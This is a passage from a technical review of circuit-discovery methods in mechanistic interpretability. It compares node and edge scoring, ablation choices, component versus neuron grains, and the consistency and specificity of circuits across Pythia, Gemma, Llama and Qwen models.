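But the two figures aren't directly comparable. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's average, while the median is of percentages for individual prompts. If the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 98%, but the individual percentages are 75% and 1,000%. Miller and colleagues also scored nodes prompt by prompt, and the edge scores were still substantially higher, so the difference in calculation doesn't explain the whole gap.

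The effect of switching from nodes to edges also depends on the ablation. In a small model that completes argument names in Python documentation, the published circuit looked worse under resample ablation when scored by edges instead of nodes. Under mean ablation, scoring by edges would have given the circuit's discoverers more confidence in it.

Miller and colleagues then showed that even the "true" circuit can depend on the type of ablation. They used tiny transformers compiled from known programs, including one that outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". In that model, an edge from the input to the second attention layer carries only the position of each token, which the program needs but which is the same for every prompt. The edge therefore seems unnecessary under resample ablation, which puts the same information back, but is needed under zero ablation, which removes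 it.

Earlier researchers had counted this edge as part of the true circuit when they tested three discovery algorithms that used or approximated resample ablation, and the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues instead used the circuit that resample ablation requires as the reference, and made all three algorithms score edges. Each algorithm then recovered the reference circuit perfectly.

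Two of the algorithms had originally scored nodes, and the earlier researchers had converted the results to edges by including every edge between two selected nodes. This conversion can't represent a circuit in which two nodes both matter but the edge between them doesn't.

### Seventy-five circuits for one task

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares node and edge scoring in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task is to continue a repeated sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should output "D". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. They ran ACDC on three sets of prompts for each condition in each model, which gave 75 circuits.

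In every model, two circuits from the same band shared slightly more of their edges than two circuits from different bands. The circuits therefore looked specialised at first, and a researcher who compared only their edges might have concluded that the models copy rare and common words differently.

To test this, the researchers started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions. They then added the edges that appeared in only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose. If those edges were specialised, they should have helped mainly in the condition where ACDC found them, but they helped almost as much in the others.

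| Pythia model | Share of circuit edges in the strict core | Share of the circuit's accuracy that the core keeps | Gain from one-condition edges elsewhere, relative to the gain in their own condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 74% | 71% | 81% |
| 160M | 51% | 67% | 93% |
| 410M | 36% | 53% | 96% |
| 1B | 39% | 45% | 94% |
| 1.4B | 27% | 14% | 97% |

Together, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters.

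The strict core's accuracy depended heavily on the scoring method. Edge-level scoring keeps only the selected edges, while source-level scoring keeps all the outgoing connections of any component with at least one selected edge. In Pythia-1.4B, the core's accuracy was 12% at the edge level and about 97% at the source level, a difference of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points. Source-level scoring can therefore make a badly incomplete circuit look almost complete.

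The 85-point figure doesn't apply to circuits in general. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B already averaged 88% accuracy at the edge level, so source-level scoring could raise that average by at most 12 points.

Scoring by components doesn't always give a higher score. The extra connections raised accuracy in Pythia but lowered the logit difference in GPT-2 small. The metrics also differ, since accuracy can't exceed 100% but a circuit's logit difference can exceed the full model's.

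Some of the variation between circuits came from which prompts were sampled. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet each circuit worked about as well on the prompts used to find the others as on its own prompts.

A method that never finds specialisation would also have produced these results, so the researchers built a positive control. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue at the start of the prompt meant "copy the word that followed this one earlier", and another meant "ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table". Seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablating attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and ablating MLP blocks did the reverse.

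The circuits ACDC found in these six models differed between rules in both structure and function. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit), compared with 0.21 for circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This is good evidence that the method can detect separate mechanisms, though a split between attention and MLP blocks is an easy case.

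Some of the other evidence is weaker. Patching the residual stream at the final position from one band to another made the output follow the donor at least 94% of the time in the models above 70M parameters. But the patch worked best in the last few layers, where the vector largely contains the finished answer, so it would probably have worked even if the model had reached that answer by different routes.

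The edges specific to one condition also helped that condition slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. The researchers attribute this difference to resample ablation because it disappeared under zero ablation. In the three largest models, however, zero ablation left accuracy near chance, so there was little room for a difference to appear. ACDC kept or removed each edge for the whole prompt, so the experiment can't rule out specialisation at particular token positions.

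### Consistent components and specific neurons

A circuit can reproduce a behaviour without revealing much about it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) proposes two further criteria. A circuit is consistent if the same units recur across examples of a task, and specific if ablating it harms that task more than ablating another task's circuit does.

They tested five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, a multiple-choice colour task, and an easier and a harder set of science questions. For each prompt, they scored either all the components or all the MLP neurons and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit was the set of units kept for at least half of its 1,000 prompts. Reuse is the share of the units kept for a single prompt that belong to the task's circuit.

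The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average it loses when they ablate the other five tasks' circuits. Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main results and repeated the tests with mean ablation. They scored units with EAP-IG and with RelP, which calculates the gradient through a modified backward pass.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
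|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

Component circuits were consistent but hardly specific, and neuron circuits were the reverse. For most tasks, the few neurons that recurred were important. With EAP-IG, ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating the same number of random neurons, by an average of 49% of the task's original accuracy.

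The indirect-object task was an exception. Ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged, probably because the neuron search excluded attention heads, which perform most of the computation in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

The same computation can show high reuse of components and low reuse of neurons. If an MLP block has ten neurons, and a different one supplies the answer on each of ten prompts, the block matters every time, so its reuse is 100%, but no neuron matters more than once. A researcher would want the block-level result to learn where the model stores its answers and the neuron-level result to learn what a particular prompt activates.

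### Why equal percentages are not equal tests

The contrast is partly due to the cut-off. The models have 234 to 1,188 components, but 300 to 1,000 times as many neurons. Even the smallest neuron cut-off that Li and Subramani tried, 1%, selects about 2,300 or more neurons per prompt, which is more than the total number of components in any of the models.

The 10% cut-off is especially uninformative for components in Gemma 2 2B. It selects 24 of the model's 234 components (208 heads and 26 MLP blocks). On addition prompts, an average of 23.7 of those 24 were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 22, so high overlap between tasks is almost guaranteed when MLP blocks get the highest scores. Ablating such a circuit removes nearly every MLP block, which would harm almost any task.

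The cut-off can include more attention heads in the Llama and Qwen models, but it still selected all 28 of Llama's MLP blocks for addition and about 35 of Qwen's 36.

RelP's results support this explanation in the Gemma models. RelP selected many more attention heads there, and its component circuits had a specificity gap of about 13 points, compared with about 1 point or less for EAP-IG. But its component circuits in the Llama and Qwen models had gaps close to zero, so a surplus of MLP blocks can't be the only reason for low specificity.

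Some components were specific to a task. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components that belonged to the addition circuit and not to another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost an average of 25%. For each of the other five tasks, ablating the components exclusive to its circuit harmed other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

The specificity of neurons also depends on the cut-off. When Li and Subramani kept the top 30% for each prompt instead of the top 10%, the gap fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points with EAP-IG and from 26.8 to 14.8 with RelP. A fairer comparison between grains would use cut-offs at which ablating either circuit harms its own task equally, then compare how much each ablation harms other tasks.

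### Disagreement at a fixed grain

In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a library that can run the same discovery method on components or neurons. They compared the two on the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B, keeping 70% of the units each time. They replaced everything outside the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt (the patching score) or with zeros (the ablation score). A score of 1 matches the full model's performance, and 0 matches its performance on the corrupted prompt.

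| Method | Units | Patching score | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Components | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| EAP | Neurons | 0.89 | −0.35 |
| EAP-IG | Components | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| EAP-IG | Neurons | 1.00 | 0.24 |

The neuron circuits did somewhat worse under ablation, and the one from EAP favoured the wrong name. This is weak evidence about grain, because the comparison used one task, one model and one random seed. The high patching scores also aren't surprising, because a circuit that keeps 70% of a model isolates very little.

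Studies also differ in what they call a "neuron". CircuitKIT includes the individual channels of attention heads, which Li and Subramani left out. For MLP blocks, its default is to count each number that the block reads from or writes to the residual stream. For this comparison, Seth and colleagues instead used the numbers inside the block, which is the more common meaning.

Changing the method made a larger difference than changing the grain. Seth and colleagues ran six discovery methods on GPT-2 small, all at the level of components, and the faithfulness scores for ablation ranged from 0.04 to 1.00. One method, CD-T, scored 0.89 for patching and 1.00 for ablation, although its 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 heads that the researchers took from Wang and colleagues' circuit. Both scores are for a much larger circuit than those 15 components, so they don't show that the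 model can do the task without Wang and colleagues' heads.

ACDC had the lowest scores in this comparison, which Seth and colleagues attribute to converting its edges into a fixed number of components. In the Pythia experiments, where the researchers did not convert ACDC's edges, it recovered 79% to 99% of the models' accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size recovered 2% to 15% in the models above 70M parameters. The models and tasks were different, but a ranking of methods at one grain shouldn't be assumed to hold at another.

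Two methods can also select mostly different units. In Li and Subramani's experiments, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. The EAP-IG component circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. The broad contrast in consistency and specificity held with both methods, but the units in a circuit depended heavily on the method.

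### Telling the explanations apart

Circuits found at different grains can differ because patching at each grain tests something different, because a model has many equivalent circuits, or because the method is noisy. The example of the MLP block with ten neurons fits the first explanation, and the Pythia results fit a mixture of the other two. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were not unique by enumerating them in tiny networks, and the Pythia results extend this kind of non-uniqueness to models with over a billion parameters.

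"Equivalent circuits" can mean that many subsets of a model pass the same test, or that the model has several independent ways to do the task. The Pythia results support the first reading. Removing the circuit lowered accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the other six. A fully independent backup should have kept working, so the circuits are better described as variations around a shared core.

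The edges outside the core could still be partial substitutes for each other. To find out, a researcher could take two circuits for the same task and ablate the edges that only one of them contains, leaving the rest of the model intact. Repeating this for the other circuit, and then for both sets of edges together, would distinguish several possibilities:

| Edges only in circuit 1 | Edges only in circuit 2 | Both sets together | Likely explanation |
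|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Little harm | Large harm | The sets can replace each other |
| Little harm | Little harm | Little harm | The model needs neither set, so their selection was probably noise |
| Harm mainly on circuit 1's prompts | Harm mainly on circuit 2's prompts | Harm on both | The prompts use different computations |

A result in the second row could also mean that a third set of edges can take over, so the researcher should repeat the test with edges from several circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* likewise says that showing pathways are independent would require ablating several circuits.

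Noise from the choice of prompts should shrink as the number of prompts grows. If repeated searches with more prompts converge on the same edges, the earlier differences came mostly from that noise. If the searches keep finding different edges and every circuit still works, there are probably several equivalent circuits, and each search returns one of them.

To compare grains, a researcher could add up the neuron scores within each MLP block and check whether the highest-scoring blocks are the same ones that a search over blocks finds. The right baseline is the overlap between two searches at the same grain on different prompts. If the overlap across grains is about as high, the two grains locate the computation in the same places and differ only in detail. A much lower overlap means that changing the grain changed which blocks were found.

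This still wouldn't explain why so few neurons recur between prompts. An experiment by Li and Subramani suggests a possible reason. They repeated the indirect-object experiment in Gemma 2 2B with sparse-autoencoder features. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features made the correct name more than 100,000 times less likely. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

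The missing control is to ablate one prompt's features while the model processes another prompt. If the features select particular names, the ablation should do much less harm when the two prompts use different names than when they use the same ones. If the harm is equal, the features aren't specific to the names, and the low reuse is better explained by noise or by interchangeable features.
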